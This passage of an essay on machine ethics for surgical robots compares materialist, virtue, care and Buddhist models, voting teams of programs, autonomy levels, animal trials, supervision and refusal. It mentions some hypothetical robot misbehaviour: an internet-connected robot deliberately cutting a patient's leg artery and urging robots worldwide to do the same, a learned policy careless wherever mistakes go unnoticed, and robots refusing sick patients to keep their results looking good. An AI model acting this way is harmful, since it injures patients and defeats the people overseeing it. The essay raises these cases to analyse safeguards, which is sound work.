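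## Other normative models: materialism, virtue, care and mixed teams

A robot could follow guides other than duties, expected harm and surgeons' demonstrations. Bendel's third question is whether other normative models apply, "for instance, a materialistic concept", but his chapter does not explain the phrase. His other writings show where he probably found it.

### The materialistic concept

In *Robots between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, Bendel (2015) asks again whether machines could follow something other than duties or consequences, this time citing a list of seven models by the philosopher Annemarie Pieper, one of which is materialistic. Pieper's *Einführung in die Ethik*, a German introduction to ethics, includes two kinds of theory in that category, physiological ethics and Marxist ethics. So the "materialistic concept" is probably a textbook category that Bendel picked as an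 example. He had already expressed doubts about it in ict's *Über gute und böse Maschinen* ("On good and evil machines"), a 2013 magazine article. There he wrote, without explaining why, that most classical models seem to suit machines well and that most modern ones, such as the existentialist and materialist approaches, suit them less well.

Bendel never described a materialist surgical robot, so any account of one is an interpretation. On a physiological reading, only measurable states of the body count morally. The robot would store healthy ranges for blood pressure, oxygen, blood loss and organ function. It would predict how far each action would push the patient outside those ranges, and take the action with the smallest total departure. In the gallbladder case it would probably call a surgeon, as a robot that minimises expected harm does, because most of the harms in that case are bodily.

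The two robots could differ over consent. A refusal is not a bodily state, so the physiological robot would cut out the growth on the bowel if that improved the patient's health, and it would open the abdomen of the woman who had refused open surgery. That is a strong reason not to let it decide alone. In its favour, a sensor or laboratory test can measure every quantity it uses, whereas nobody can measure the 60 units of harm in the gallbladder case. A cut can also raise an anaesthetised patient's heart rate and blood pressure even though she feels nothing. The physiological robot would notice this and ask the anaesthetist to treat it, whereas HedonMed, which counts only happiness, has no direct reason to notice.

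On a Marxist reading, the designer would ask whose economic interests the robot's standards serve and store, beside each weight, who gains from it. Suppose the robot is 98% sure it has identified the duct. Cutting then has an expected harm of 1.2 units, and calling a surgeon has 1.6, including 1 unit for delay, so the robot cuts. But if half of that unit is really the hospital's cost for theatre time, the expected harm to the patient from calling is only 1.1 units, and the robot should call. The robot would still compare expected harms in the same way, but an auditor would have a good reason to check the numbers.

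"Materialism" can also mean the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. This view is relevant to the debate about whether a machine could be conscious, but it doesn't determine where a surgical robot should cut.

Bendel's chapter in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection also suggests that people could develop new normative models that machines can process easily. One could imagine a model that ranks actions by how easily someone could undo them. In the gallbladder case, calling a surgeon would come first and cutting last. Such a model is attractive because a robot may be able to judge whether it can reverse a step even when it cannot judge how bad the result would be. But the model would favour postponing surgery indefinitely, since every operation depends on irreversible cuts. Ease of processing is also a poor reason to adopt a moral standard, because the patient has to live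 with the result.

### Virtue as a learned disposition

Of Pieper's seven models, Bendel finds the traditional one, virtue ethics, promising. A machine would acquire virtues such as wisdom, justice, courage and temperance, and their interaction would determine the right action. His example is the GOODBOT, a chatbot that his students built in 2013 and 2014. It tells the truth unless the truth would hurt the user and the user insists on an answer, and in extreme cases it gives out the number of a national emergency hotline. This is a weak example because the GOODBOT ranks one rule above another, which is how a duty-following machine handles conflicts.

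Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, offer a mechanism closer to Aristotle's account, in which people become virtuous through practice and experience. They propose that engineers first give a machine the capacity to form dispositions, then place it where it can learn good ones. The machine would learn by trial and reward, with the reward coming from people's reactions, from reflection on its past actions, and from watching moral exemplars (people whose conduct is unusually good).

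To learn from exemplars, the machine would use inverse reinforcement learning, which the researchers behind METHAD also tried. Let π_E be the exemplar's policy and V_R(π) the total reward that a policy π can expect under a reward function R. The program looks for an R such that

V_R(π_E) ≥ V_R(π) for every alternative policy π.

It looks for goals that would make the exemplar's behaviour the best available, and the machine then trains its own policy to pursue them. SRT-H instead copies movements. If a patient's anatomy is unusual, the copied movement may be wrong, but a robot that has learned what the surgeon was trying to protect could find a different movement that protects it.

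Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since every policy then does equally well. More realistically, a surgeon may stop and call a colleague because she fears for the patient or because she fears a lawsuit, and her recorded behaviour could be the same in both cases. A robot that inferred the second motive would be less careful wherever a mistake was unlikely to be discovered. Engineers could tell the two motives apart only by finding situations where they lead to different actions.

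For Aristotle, a virtue lies between two extremes, as courage lies between foolhardiness and cowardice. In surgery, cutting too readily would be foolhardy and calling for help at every doubt would be cowardly. A simple program could store courage as a threshold, the risk of error above which the robot calls for help. Practical wisdom would then be knowing how the threshold should change with the situation. If an admired surgeon cuts when the risk is 1% or 2% and calls when it is 4% or 6%, her threshold is between 2% and 4%. The threshold calculated from expected harm was about 2.7%, so the virtuous robot and the one that calculates expected harm would mostly act alike. The virtuous robot doesn't need a figure for the harm of a bile duct injury, but it does need examples from many kinds of operation, because the right threshold for a small vein is far higher.

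Berberich and Diepold also stress moral attention, the ability to notice that a situation calls for a moral decision. It is easy to judge that someone should offer an elderly passenger a seat on a full bus, but harder to notice that she is standing. Berberich and Diepold propose a map of moral importance, modelled on a machine vision technique that scores each part of an image by how much it stands out. Some scores would depend on others, as the passenger's need matters more when no seats are free. In a surgical robot, an unidentified tube could score low while the robot is lifting the liver and high when the next step is a cut. Such a map could help the robot recognise when to hand over.

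Virtue ethics is often criticized for giving no procedure, and Bendel doubts that virtue would help a car choose between two groups of pedestrians. Berberich and Diepold answer that such dilemmas are unrealistic and leave out the details on which a good decision depends. Their reply is fair for trolley problems but less convincing for surgery, where a robot with two bleeding vessels in view has to choose between them. Berberich and Diepold admit that rare, extreme situations are a problem for their own method, since a machine that learned only in the real world would meet too few of them. Simulation may be the best option, though it always differs from reality in some way. They also accept that a machine that learns in the real world needs safety constraints on what it may try. In surgery, those constraints would be the hard limits that a duty-based design starts from.

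The other complaint is that virtue requires character. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person knowingly chooses good acts for their own sake, which no surgical robot does. Berberich and Diepold set aside whether a machine's morality is genuine and use "moral" functionally, as computer scientists use "intelligent". They add that Aristotle's eudaimonia, usually translated as happiness, means doing well at one's characteristic function and does not require pleasant feelings. A surgical robot has an obvious function, but they concede that the major challenge is specifying a numerical reward for performing it well.

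In *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University, Stenseke (2025) implements the idea in working software. Stenseke treats virtues as dispositions that an agent learns from experience, and tests this framework on simulated agents facing a tragedy of the commons, where each individual gains by overusing a shared resource until everyone loses. The agents learned to deal with problems of cooperation. Surgeons' attention is also a shared resource. If ten robots each call at the slightest doubt, the one surgeon on duty will be busy when a patient starts to bleed. A robot that had learned moderation might call less often over trivial doubts. Nobody has shown that such a disposition would carry over from a simulation to an operating theatre, and a hospital could also solve the problem by employing a second surgeon.

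Stenseke argues more generally that engineers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, paying close attention to the human practice in which each machine will work, including its non-moral parts. This seems right for surgery, because whether a pause is cautious or reckless depends on what the anaesthetist is doing at that moment, and no general theory of virtue covers that.

### Care and know-how

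Care ethics starts from the relationship between someone who needs care and someone who gives it. In a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, Mark Coeckelbergh argues that good care depends on know-how, the practical skill of engaging carefully with patients. He would judge a new machine by how it affects carers' know-how and whether it encourages a less careful way of working. Staff would need skill in handling the machine and new know-how in handling people.

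This is mainly a standard for people who introduce robots, but it could change what a robot does. A robot could record how often each surgeon has recently dissected a gallbladder by hand, and offer to leave a routine dissection to one who is out of practice. It could also hand over early enough before a difficult step for the surgeon to study the anatomy. This might expose today's patient to slightly more risk to keep the surgeon skilled for later patients, but that patient also benefits from a surgeon who can take over competently. Which effect is larger will depend on how often the surgeon has to take over from the robot.

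Aimee van Wynsberghe applied care ethics to the design of healthcare robots. Her care-centred design uses four elements of good care from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in meeting it, and responsiveness, which means checking how the person receives the care. Designers examine how each element appears in an existing practice and how a robot would affect it. The robot does not reason about care, which fits her later view that machines do not need moral reasoning.

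Responsiveness is the hardest of the four to preserve in surgery, because the patient is unconscious. A designer could partly replace it by linking the robot's record of an operation to the patient's recovery, so engineers learn whether a technique that looked neat led to months of pain. Critics can fairly say that care ethics does not rank the three options in the gallbladder case. Its defenders can answer that it was meant to shape the practice, and that a well-run practice would have a surgeon near enough to make the ranking easy.

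A Buddhist proposal is closer to an instruction a robot could execute. *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion* (Miao, 2026) describes a "compassion driven ethical governor", a program that continuously checks sensor data for signs of distress, confusion or unmet need. When it finds them, it can change the planned action, prioritize relieving the suffering or seek help. Winfield's governor blocks actions that its simulation predicts will be harmful, while Miao's responds to a person's present condition. Miao's worked example is a robot caring for elderly people.

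In surgery, the governor would be most useful when the patient is awake under local anaesthetic. If she flinched or seemed frightened, the robot could hold still and alert the surgeon, even if the instrument was on its planned path. Miao adds that a compassionate system should engage with distress rather than shut down, which is sensible advice for surgery, where a robot may have a clamp half closed on a vessel. The proposal also draws on *mettā*, goodwill that does not depend on who someone is or how they respond. This principle is also useful when the patient is unconscious and cannot respond at all.

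But relieving suffering can conflict with respecting a refusal. A governor that put relief first might favour opening the bleeding woman's abdomen even though she had refused the operation. *Upekṣā*, the Buddhist ideal of even-mindedness, could restrain a hasty response, but it does not determine whose judgment should prevail. Miao proposes the governor as a design and reports no test of it. Detecting distress reliably would also be difficult when a surgical drape covers the patient's face.

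### The five pillars of surgery

Surgery has its own version of relationship ethics. Rudzicz and Saqur summarise five "moral pillars" that the surgeon Miles Little drew from his own practice and the literature. The pillars begin with the patient's surrender of control over her body to a team that she expects to rescue her. The last column of the table adds something a robot could do in response to each pillar.

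| Pillar | What it means for the patient | A possible response by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | She surrenders to the team and expects it to save her | Keep a vessel clamped until a person takes over |
| Proximity | Others see and touch parts of her that she cannot see | Report an unexpected finding before acting on it |
| Ordeal | She accepts pain, risk and disruption | Count a second operation as a harm in itself |
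| Aftermath | Physical and psychological scars remain | Predict injuries that appear only after the operation |
| Presence | She wants access to the team | Keep a record that she can understand |

From the standpoint of rescue, a robot that simply halts abandons the patient, who has surrendered control and depends on whoever is operating. Halting is therefore not neutral, though a safety engineer may treat it that way. Rudzicz and Saqur worry that this pillar may crumble as automation increases, because patients expect a human rescuer to feel some urgency and cannot expect it of a machine. A robot could still act urgently, for example by pressing on a bleeding vessel while it calls for help, but patients might not find that reassuring.

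They are more optimistic about presence. Patients may care more about a surgeon's stamina and time than about charm, so a less personable machine may be acceptable if its information is always available and understandable. Proximity is more complicated. A robot doesn't need the emotional distance that surgeons often keep to protect themselves from the pain of failure. But software may find patterns in a patient's data that are too complex for anyone to explain to her, and it is then unclear how far the team may act on them.

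In the gallbladder case, the pillars draw attention to burdens that the 4 units for partial removal may leave out. The patient might need a second operation, with another surrender and another ordeal. If that raised the figure to 8 units, the robot would still call a surgeon. If no surgeon were available, it would prefer cutting, at 3 units, by a wider margin than before. The pillars can therefore strengthen the case for the riskier option, which is surprising for an ethics that begins with vulnerability.

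The pillars also give no guidance when they conflict. Rescue seems to favour opening the abdomen of the woman who refused open surgery. The best reply is that patient and surgeon have to negotiate the terms of the rescue in advance, and she had accepted only some forms of it. Rudzicz and Saqur themselves suggest that a list of factual questions about a case may suit computation better than broad principles such as the pillars. A designer might use the pillars to decide which facts the robot should record.

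### Teams of machines that judge differently

A single learned policy could spread the same tendency through thousands of operating theatres. Christopher Santos-Lang's moral ecology, another contribution to van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, would avoid this by combining machines that judge in different ways. A human brain mixes several ways of judging and adapts them to circumstances, whereas Santos-Lang spreads the mixture across individuals. He wants engineers to build diverse teams of machines that imitate the best human teams, rather than mass-produce copies of the best individual.

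A surgical robot could run a team of three programs. The first follows a rule that allows cutting only with at least 99.5% confidence, the second minimises expected harm, and the third copies what most surgeons did. Each program approves the options it finds acceptable. In the gallbladder case, the first approves both partial removal and calling, the second approves only calling, and the third, if most of the recorded surgeons cut, approves only cutting. The robot therefore calls, because that option has two approvals and no other has more than one.

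The voting rule matters as much as the members. At 99% confidence the calculator would switch to cutting, so cutting would win by two votes to one and the hard constraint would be outvoted. Giving every member a veto over cutting would make the constraint binding again, but the team would also reject more safe cuts. If each program wrongly approves 5% of dangerous cuts and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, independently of the others, the three together would approve about 0.01% of dangerous cuts and reject about 14% of safe ones.

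| Rule for cutting | Dangerous cuts approved | Safe cuts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One program decides | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three must agree | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 0.01% | 14% |

These gains depend on independence, which the team would largely lose if all three programs used the same software to identify the duct. Discussion can also reduce independence, as it may in a jury of language models, so the programs should vote before seeing each other's answers.

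A team can also deadlock if one member vetoes cutting and another vetoes waiting. Bendel discusses a similar problem using Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal bundles of hay, and suggests that a robot facing equally strong stimuli should gather more information. A surgical team of programs could request an X-ray of the bile ducts with a contrast dye. There may be no time for that if a vessel is bleeding, so the designers would have to decide in advance which member takes over. Calling a surgeon is a good default for the gallbladder, but during a bleed the robot should also press on the vessel.

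Diversity could instead come from giving each hospital a differently trained robot. A hidden fault would then injure fewer patients, and a patient who thought one robot too ready to cut could go elsewhere. However, some patients would get a worse robot than others. Surgeons already vary in quality too, but a manufacturer that knew which robot was worse could hardly justify keeping it in use for the sake of variety.

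### Which of these are rivals to duties and consequences

A rival theory has to give its own reason why an act is right. The physiological reading of materialism does not, since it is consequentialism with a short list of harms. The Marxist reading is a criticism of the people who set the weights, and the five pillars are things any theory should consider. Moral ecology is a way of organising machines into a team, and each member must already have its own standard.

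Virtue ethics and care ethics are rival accounts of human morality, because virtue ethics explains right action by good character and care ethics explains it by a good relationship. They become less distinct when engineers build them into machines. Berberich and Diepold's machine would maximise a reward, much as a consequentialist machine maximises value. Both it and HedonMed would learn, since HedonMed would revise its everyday rules as evidence accumulated, although Berberich and Diepold argue that utilitarianism, unlike virtue ethics, provides for no learning process. The remaining difference is that their machine would take its values from the conduct of admired surgeons, while HedonMed would take its values from an estimate of patients' happiness.

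A designer can therefore combine most of these models without contradiction. One robot could learn from good surgeons when to stop, count a second operation as an ordeal for the patient, and put each irreversible cut to a vote. The designer would still have to decide what the robot should do when those surgeons would continue but the patient has refused.

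## How much autonomy a surgical robot should have

Whichever standard a designer builds into a surgical robot, someone must still decide which choices the robot may make without a surgeon. Bendel's fourth question is how autonomous the robot should be, and the answer can differ from one choice to another. A hospital could let the same robot hold tissue aside by itself, require it to ask before it cuts, and never let it decide whether to continue against a patient's wishes.

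### Levels of machine autonomy

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a six-level scale of autonomy for medical robots, because the field had nothing like the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Follows the surgeon's movements | A teleoperated robot that scales movements down |
| 1: assistance | Guides or restricts movements while the surgeon keeps continuous control | An arm that resists at the edge of a no-go zone |
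| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a task that the surgeon starts and watches | Sewing a row of stitches where the surgeon has indicated |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Proposes ways of doing a task, and the surgeon selects or approves one | Planning and milling a bone cavity for a particular patient |
| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" |
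| 5: full autonomy | Performs a whole operation with nobody needed | None |

Up to Level 2, the surgeon decides what to do and the robot at most decides how to move. At Level 3 the robot suggests what to do, and at Level 4 it chooses. A robot would therefore make most of the moral decisions in the gallbladder case only at Level 4 or above.

Few robots in hospitals come close to full autonomy. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) identified 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. On a similar scale that starts at Level 1, they placed 42 of the robots, including da Vinci, at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three at Level 3 mill bone, take samples from the prostate and harvest hair follicles for transplants. One of the Level 2 robots, AquaBeam, removes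 prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. Robots therefore already cut soft tissue in people without a surgeon's hand on the instrument, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has reviewed.

Experts disagree about which level of autonomy particular machines have. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One, the successor to ROBODOC, at Level 3. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, put ROBODOC at Level 4. *Surgery 4.0* also counts bone milling as Level 4, along with laser eye surgery and radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, don't use numbered levels and describe ROBODOC as having supervised autonomy.

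The ratings differ because the higher ones are based on who moves the cutter and the lower ones on who made the plan. The plan matters more for machine ethics, because a robot that mills bone untouched for ten minutes makes no morally important choice if a surgeon approved every cut beforehand.

Nagy and Haidegger add two scales, one for the difficulty of the surroundings and one for the difficulty of the task. ROBODOC scores 3 out of 5 on both. Their example of a level 5 task is stopping acute bleeding, because it requires knowing the anatomy and predicting what will happen next. A hospital could reasonably allow a robot a great deal of autonomy when working on bone but very little when treating a bleeding vessel.

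### Trials on animals and people

Autonomous surgery on soft tissue has moved from dead tissue to living animals. In an early success, STAR, the robot that shares control according to its certainty, joined pieces of bowel in live animals better than human surgeons did, according to *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* (Gültekin, Karabük and Köse, 2021). The table lists the main trials since then, except SRT-H's operations on organs from dead pigs.

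| System and date | Subject | What the robot did by itself |
|---|---|---|
| STAR, 2022 | Live pig | Joined two ends of bowel through small incisions |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong, announced August 2025 | Live animal | Held tissue aside, picked up gauze, clipped blood vessels |
| MedBot's Toumai, December 2025 | Live pig | Removed the gallbladder |
| ARISE, January 2026 | Pig eyes and live animals | Gave injections inside the eye |
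| Humanoid robots, July 2026 | Two live animals | Nothing, because a surgeon controlled them |

The Hong Kong robot learned its movements in a simulator and used them on the animal without further training. CUHK (2025) presents it as a possible third hand for the surgeon, which would make it a Level 2 assistant. Its three tasks differ in how much harm a mistake could do. A robot that drops a piece of gauze can pick it up again, but a clip on the wrong vessel may cut off the blood supply to healthy tissue.

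The MedBot trial came closer to a whole operation. Quast reports in *No Hands on Deck* that the Shanghai company trained its model on 23,000 recorded surgeries, and that the robot completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and the rest after minor corrections. The most important question for patients is which steps needed correction. Grasping the gallbladder a second time does no harm, but if the robot has to repeat a cut, the first one went wrong.

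Quast also describes ARISE, an eye-injection robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It succeeded in every injection it attempted, with positioning errors about 80% smaller than those of unaided hands and 55% smaller than those of a teleoperated robot. These results are strong evidence that a robot should place the needle, but they have little bearing on whether a robot should decide that an eye needs an injection.

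The humanoid robots looked the most like surgeons but had the least autonomy. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two gallbladder removals, one by a robot with a human assistant and one by two robots side by side. The team had to recalibrate the robots several times. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidní robot poprvé odstranil žlučník živému praseti. Teleoperace obešla limity jemné motoriky* adds that the surgeon spent 56 minutes at the console in the first operation and 32 in the second. The second operation involved a small bile leak and some bleeding from the liver. The robots made no decisions themselves, so they belong near the bottom of Yang and colleagues' scale.

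No comparable trial on people has appeared. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of chest cancer surgery, identifies no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. In September, Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Some researchers quoted by Quast expect human trials within a decade. That leaves time to settle what such a robot may decide, but perhaps not much, given how far the animal trials have come since 2022.

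### A surgeon always in the loop

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, want a surgeon in the loop during every operation, at least for now. They rely on the precautionary principle ("better safe than sorry"). Their framework is called HOT-Bot, for humane, oversight and transparency. Oversight means the surgeon can correct, override or stop the robot at any time and remains accountable for the operation. Transparency means patients learn beforehand that the robot uses AI and what its limits are.

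Two invented cases illustrate the danger. In the first, a Level 4 robot finishes the planned operation while the surgeon is out of the loop, and it doesn't detect a treatable malignant growth next to the site. The patient goes home after three days. Six months later she sees her doctor with weight loss, pain and bleeding from the growth, which is now much larger. Nobody had told her that a robot with AI would operate.

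This case shows how much harm a missed finding can do, but it does not show that a surgeon would have seen the growth. A surgeon concentrating on the robot's instruments may easily overlook what is beside them. Better software might have helped more. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in General Surgery* (Seifi, Sahrai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AiLES that finds hidden growths during keyhole operations with high sensitivity. Its effect on patients' long-term health still needs testing in several hospitals.

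Jones and Bramstedt also consider a variation in which the robot does recognise the growth but is unsure whether to cut it out, tell the surgeon or ignore it. The argument for a surgeon is much stronger here because the uncertainty is about what the patient would accept, as with the growth on the bowel that the consent form did not mention. A better camera would not reduce that uncertainty.

In Jones and Bramstedt's second case, a robot connected to the internet deliberately severs the main artery and vein to a patient's leg during a hernia repair. It encourages other robots around the world to do the same, which endangers more than 50,000 patients. A surgeon with a stop button would probably be too late to prevent the first cut. Disconnecting the robots from each other during surgery and putting a no-go zone around the artery would protect patients more reliably. Jones and Bramstedt leave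 such engineering to others, but they would presumably welcome both measures, since they ask for ethical limits in the robot's design. Neither of their cases is very good evidence for what a watching surgeon can achieve.

### How well a surgeon can supervise

Nagy and Haidegger regard the emergency hand-over from robot to surgeon as one of the most serious concerns about any robot below full autonomy. A surgeon who watches instead of operating may lose track of the situation. Over the years she may also lose some of the skill she needs to take over, and this loss is most dangerous when the robot rarely fails. They point to self-driving cars, whose drivers increasingly rely on the automation.

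Some researchers divide awareness of a situation into perceiving what is there, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. When an alarm sounds, a surgeon can see a half-dissected tube on the screen almost at once. To know whether the tube is safe to cut, she has to work out where it comes from, which she would already know if she had done the dissection herself.

Experiments with drivers give some idea of how long a surgeon might need to take over from a robot. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control of an automated car when nothing was urgent. An operating theatre is different, and a surgeon may be more attentive than a motorist, but surgical scissors can close in well under two seconds.

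In the gallbladder case, if the risk is 5% for the robot and 1% for the surgeon, a surgeon who only watches must stop at least 80% of the robot's wrong cuts to make the supervised robot as safe as she is when she operates herself. If the robot's risk were 0.5%, it would already be safer than the surgeon, and she could make matters worse by interrupting correct cuts. Supervision is therefore most valuable while a robot is still less safe than the surgeon, which is roughly the position of today's experimental machines.

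A better arrangement is for the robot to stop before each irreversible step, show the surgeon what it has identified, and wait for her approval. This gives her time to think, and she doesn't have to stop a blade that is already moving. An operation like SRT-H's, with two tubes to cut, would need only two approvals. However, she might start approving every request out of habit. A hospital could check for this by including some requests she should reject in simulated operations.

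### Limiting robots to consensus cases

Tatjana Kochetkova, in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, would use medical machines only in "consensus cases", where experts agree about what to do, and leave other decisions to people. The editors describe these as cases for which professional codes of conduct already exist. Kochetkova thinks such cases are common enough for the machines to be useful, because most situations in care are typical.

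Professional codes are too general, since a robot cannot identify a duct from a duty to minimise harm. But surgeons agree on some specific precautions. Before cutting anything in a gallbladder removal, they try to clear away the surrounding tissue until they can see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder. They call this the critical view of safety. The surgeon who controlled the humanoid robot confirmed this view before going on, and Seifi and colleagues mention software that can assess it from the camera image.

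In the gallbladder case, inflammation makes the view impossible to obtain, so a robot limited to consensus cases would not cut, even at 95% confidence. Surgeons in this position commonly remove only part of the gallbladder or ask a colleague for help, so the consensus rules out option A but leaves open the choice between B and C. The 99.5% rule gave the same result, but the consensus limit has the advantage that a surgeon can check the robot's compliance by looking at the screen.

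The main difficulty is that patients present cases the consensus does not cover. Kochetkova discusses an automated car in an accident that will kill somebody whatever it does. Without an agreed answer, the car must either stop deciding or choose at random, and she finds neither acceptable. A robot that finds inflamed tissue halfway through an operation faces a similar problem, although it can usually hold still while it waits for help. It must also detect that the situation is unfamiliar. Mark Waser, in the same collection, says a basic requirement for an ethical medical machine is to have methods for recognising situations beyond its expertise.

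A consensus can also go out of date. The critical view of safety suits a person looking at an ordinary camera image. A robot with near-infrared imaging, which STAR uses, might reliably identify a duct that a surgeon cannot see. If so, some patients would undergo an unnecessary partial removal because of the rule. Kochetkova could reply that surgeons should first agree on a new rule for such robots. That seems right, but they would need evidence of the robots' results to agree on one.

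### Letting autonomy grow with results

A third position is that a robot's autonomy should depend on how well it performs. Nagy and Haidegger say that to sell an autonomous system, a manufacturer needs to show that it performs at least as well as a human surgeon. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) write in *At the cutting edge* that developers of such systems hope for better precision, fewer errors and better outcomes. Yang and colleagues ask whether people should trust fully autonomous robots that turn out to be better than humans, but leave the question open.

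If a robot injures fewer patients than a surgeon would, keeping a surgeon in control means more patients are injured. A consequentialist would find that hard to justify. Many deontologists could also accept giving the robot control, provided each patient knew and agreed.

The comparison can mislead, however, if the robot and the surgeons treat different kinds of patients. Nagy and Haidegger point out that an expert surgeon's patients may die more often than a beginner's because the expert takes on riskier cases. Suppose that surgeons injure 0.2% of patients in easy operations and 2% in difficult ones, and that a robot's injury rates are twice as high for both. If 95% of the robot's operations are easy but only half of the surgeons' are, the robot's overall injury rate will be 0.58% and the surgeons' 1.1%, so the robot will look almost twice as safe even though it is worse at both kinds of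 operation. A fair test would randomly assign similar patients to the robot or a surgeon.

Results on one step are also weak evidence about the next. If a robot's stitches leak less than a surgeon's, that would justify letting it sew, but not letting it decide how much bowel to remove. Injury rates don't measure whether the patient's wishes were followed. A robot with an excellent record could still have opened the abdomen of the woman who refused open surgery, and if she survived, her operation would count as a success in its statistics.

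The right comparison may also vary by place. Seifi and colleagues cite an estimate that the world will need 160 million additional operations by 2030. Where there are no surgeons, a robot that is worse than an average surgeon could still be much better than no operation. This is a serious argument for more autonomy, but a hospital could use it to excuse a poor robot for years. The hospital should first have to show that no surgeon was available, even remotely.

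### The gallbladder case with no surgeon near

The theories agreed fairly well about the gallbladder case when a surgeon was close by, because calling one caused little harm. In another version of the case, the nearest surgeon is so far away that the delay causes 5 units of harm instead of 1.

| Option | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A: cut now | 0.05 × 60 | 3.0 |
| B: remove only part of the gallbladder | 4 | 4.0 |
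| C: call a surgeon | 5 + 0.01 × 60 | 5.6 |

The robot that minimises expected harm now cuts. A robot with a duty to keep the risk to the main bile duct below 0.5%, whoever makes the cut, removes part of the gallbladder, because the other two options carry risks of 5% and 1%. If its duty covers only its own cuts, it may still choose B or C, and breaking the tie by expected harm would again lead to B. The team of three programs would cut, since the program that copies most surgeons now chooses the same option as the one that calculates. Which operation the patient gets therefore depends on the software the hospital bought, even though her anatomy is the same as before.

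The case for cutting is weaker than it looks in the table. The robot estimates a 5% risk of error, and cutting is best only if the true risk is below about 6.7%, where its expected harm (60p) equals the 4 units expected from partial removal. If the robot is right only 93% of the time when it reports 95%, cutting has an expected harm of 4.2 and partial removal is better. Cutting also stops being best if the injury counts for more than 80 units instead of 60. A surgeon in the room might question the estimate, but a robot operating alone has no such check, so a careful consequentialist might also program it to remove only part of the gallbladder when the case is this close.

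A doctor could have settled much of the question before the operation by asking the patient whether she would rather accept a small risk of a lasting injury or a greater chance of needing a second operation. Her answer matters more when the robot is working far from any surgeon than when it can call for help.

Remote surgery offers another option. WSVN's *66-year-old man undergoes groundbreaking remote robotic surgery near Orlando* (2026) describes the first reported remote robotic operation in the United States. A surgeon 35 miles away removed the man's prostate in an FDA-approved study, and the same team had earlier operated on a patient in Africa. Suppose that a remote surgeon could take over the gallbladder operation after a delay that adds 1.5 units of expected harm, and that the unfamiliar view doubled the surgeon's risk of error to 2%. Calling the surgeon would then have an expected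 harm of 1.5 + 0.02 × 60 = 2.7, which is lower than that of cutting. The surgeon might only need to look at the images and advise the robot.

Remote surgery depends on a reliable connection, and a hospital should know how the robot will behave if the connection fails. But a remote surgeon can operate when none is nearby, so cases where no surgeon is available at all should become rarer.

### Refusing to operate

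Bendel asks whether a surgical robot should sometimes be able to refuse to operate. The answer depends heavily on how far the operation has progressed. Before the anaesthetic, a refusal delays the operation, and a robot should refuse to start if it has no record of consent, if an instrument fails its check or if it cannot reach a surgeon. After the first incision, it may refuse a particular step, but it must keep the patient safe until somebody takes over.

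It is harder to say what should happen when a surgeon orders a step that the robot has refused. Under HOT-Bot, the surgeon can always override the robot. Suppose she tells it to cut out the growth on the bowel, though the patient has not agreed to its removal. An override that always works makes the refusal only a warning, but without any override she could not correct a robot that has misread the consent form or failed to recognise an emergency.

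A reasonable compromise would let the surgeon override the robot's refusal after giving a reason, which the robot would store in a record the patient can see. Even if the surgeon could not override the refusal, the robot would stop only its own instruments. The surgeon could still pick up a scalpel, so the patient's protection would never depend on the robot's refusal alone.

Ryan Tonkens, in van Rysewyk and Pontier's collection, discusses robots that help patients to die at their own request. He sees it as an advantage that a robot would always assist patients who are eligible and have consented, so they would not depend on finding a willing doctor. Even if one rejects his example, it suggests that a surgical robot should not refuse operations on grounds of conscience. A patient who wants a lawful sterilisation should not have to find a hospital whose robot will perform it. The robot should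 base any refusal on her consent and safety, not on moral views that a manufacturer has given it.

Tying autonomy to results could also lead robots to refuse patients they should treat. Nagy and Haidegger note that a beginner may avoid patients in poor health, which keeps their own death rate low. A manufacturer whose licence depended on good figures would have a motive to make its robots refuse the same patients. Regulators would therefore need to count refusals as well as injuries.

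### Reporting concerns and calling for help

Bendel also asks whether the robot must express its own concerns and report unforeseen events. A robot can do this without feeling worried, by reporting that its confidence has fallen, that its camera and other sensors give conflicting readings, or that the next step does not match the consent form. Jones and Bramstedt want developers to include a way for the robot to tell the surgeon that it cannot determine what to do.

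If a surgical robot had a duty to report everything, surgeons would soon learn to ignore its alarms because most would be false. Suppose one step in 200 has a real problem, and the robot raises an alarm at 90% of those steps and at 5% of the others. In 1,000 steps, it would raise about 54 alarms, of which only four or five would be justified. Nagy and Haidegger warn that unwanted hand-over requests can also be dangerous. A designer could keep minor doubts for the written record, show more serious ones on the screen, and make the robot stop only when the next step is irreversible.

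Some reports should reach the patient after the operation. Sullins's *Ethical trust in the context of robot assisted surgery* cites the principle that a doctor may not hide an error to avoid a lawsuit or embarrassment. It also mentions a report that hospitals regularly under-reported injuries from robotic surgery. A robot that automatically recorded every near miss would make mistakes harder to hide, as long as the hospital could not delete the record. Waser thinks that documenting how a medical machine reached each decision will prove more important than the decisions themselves.

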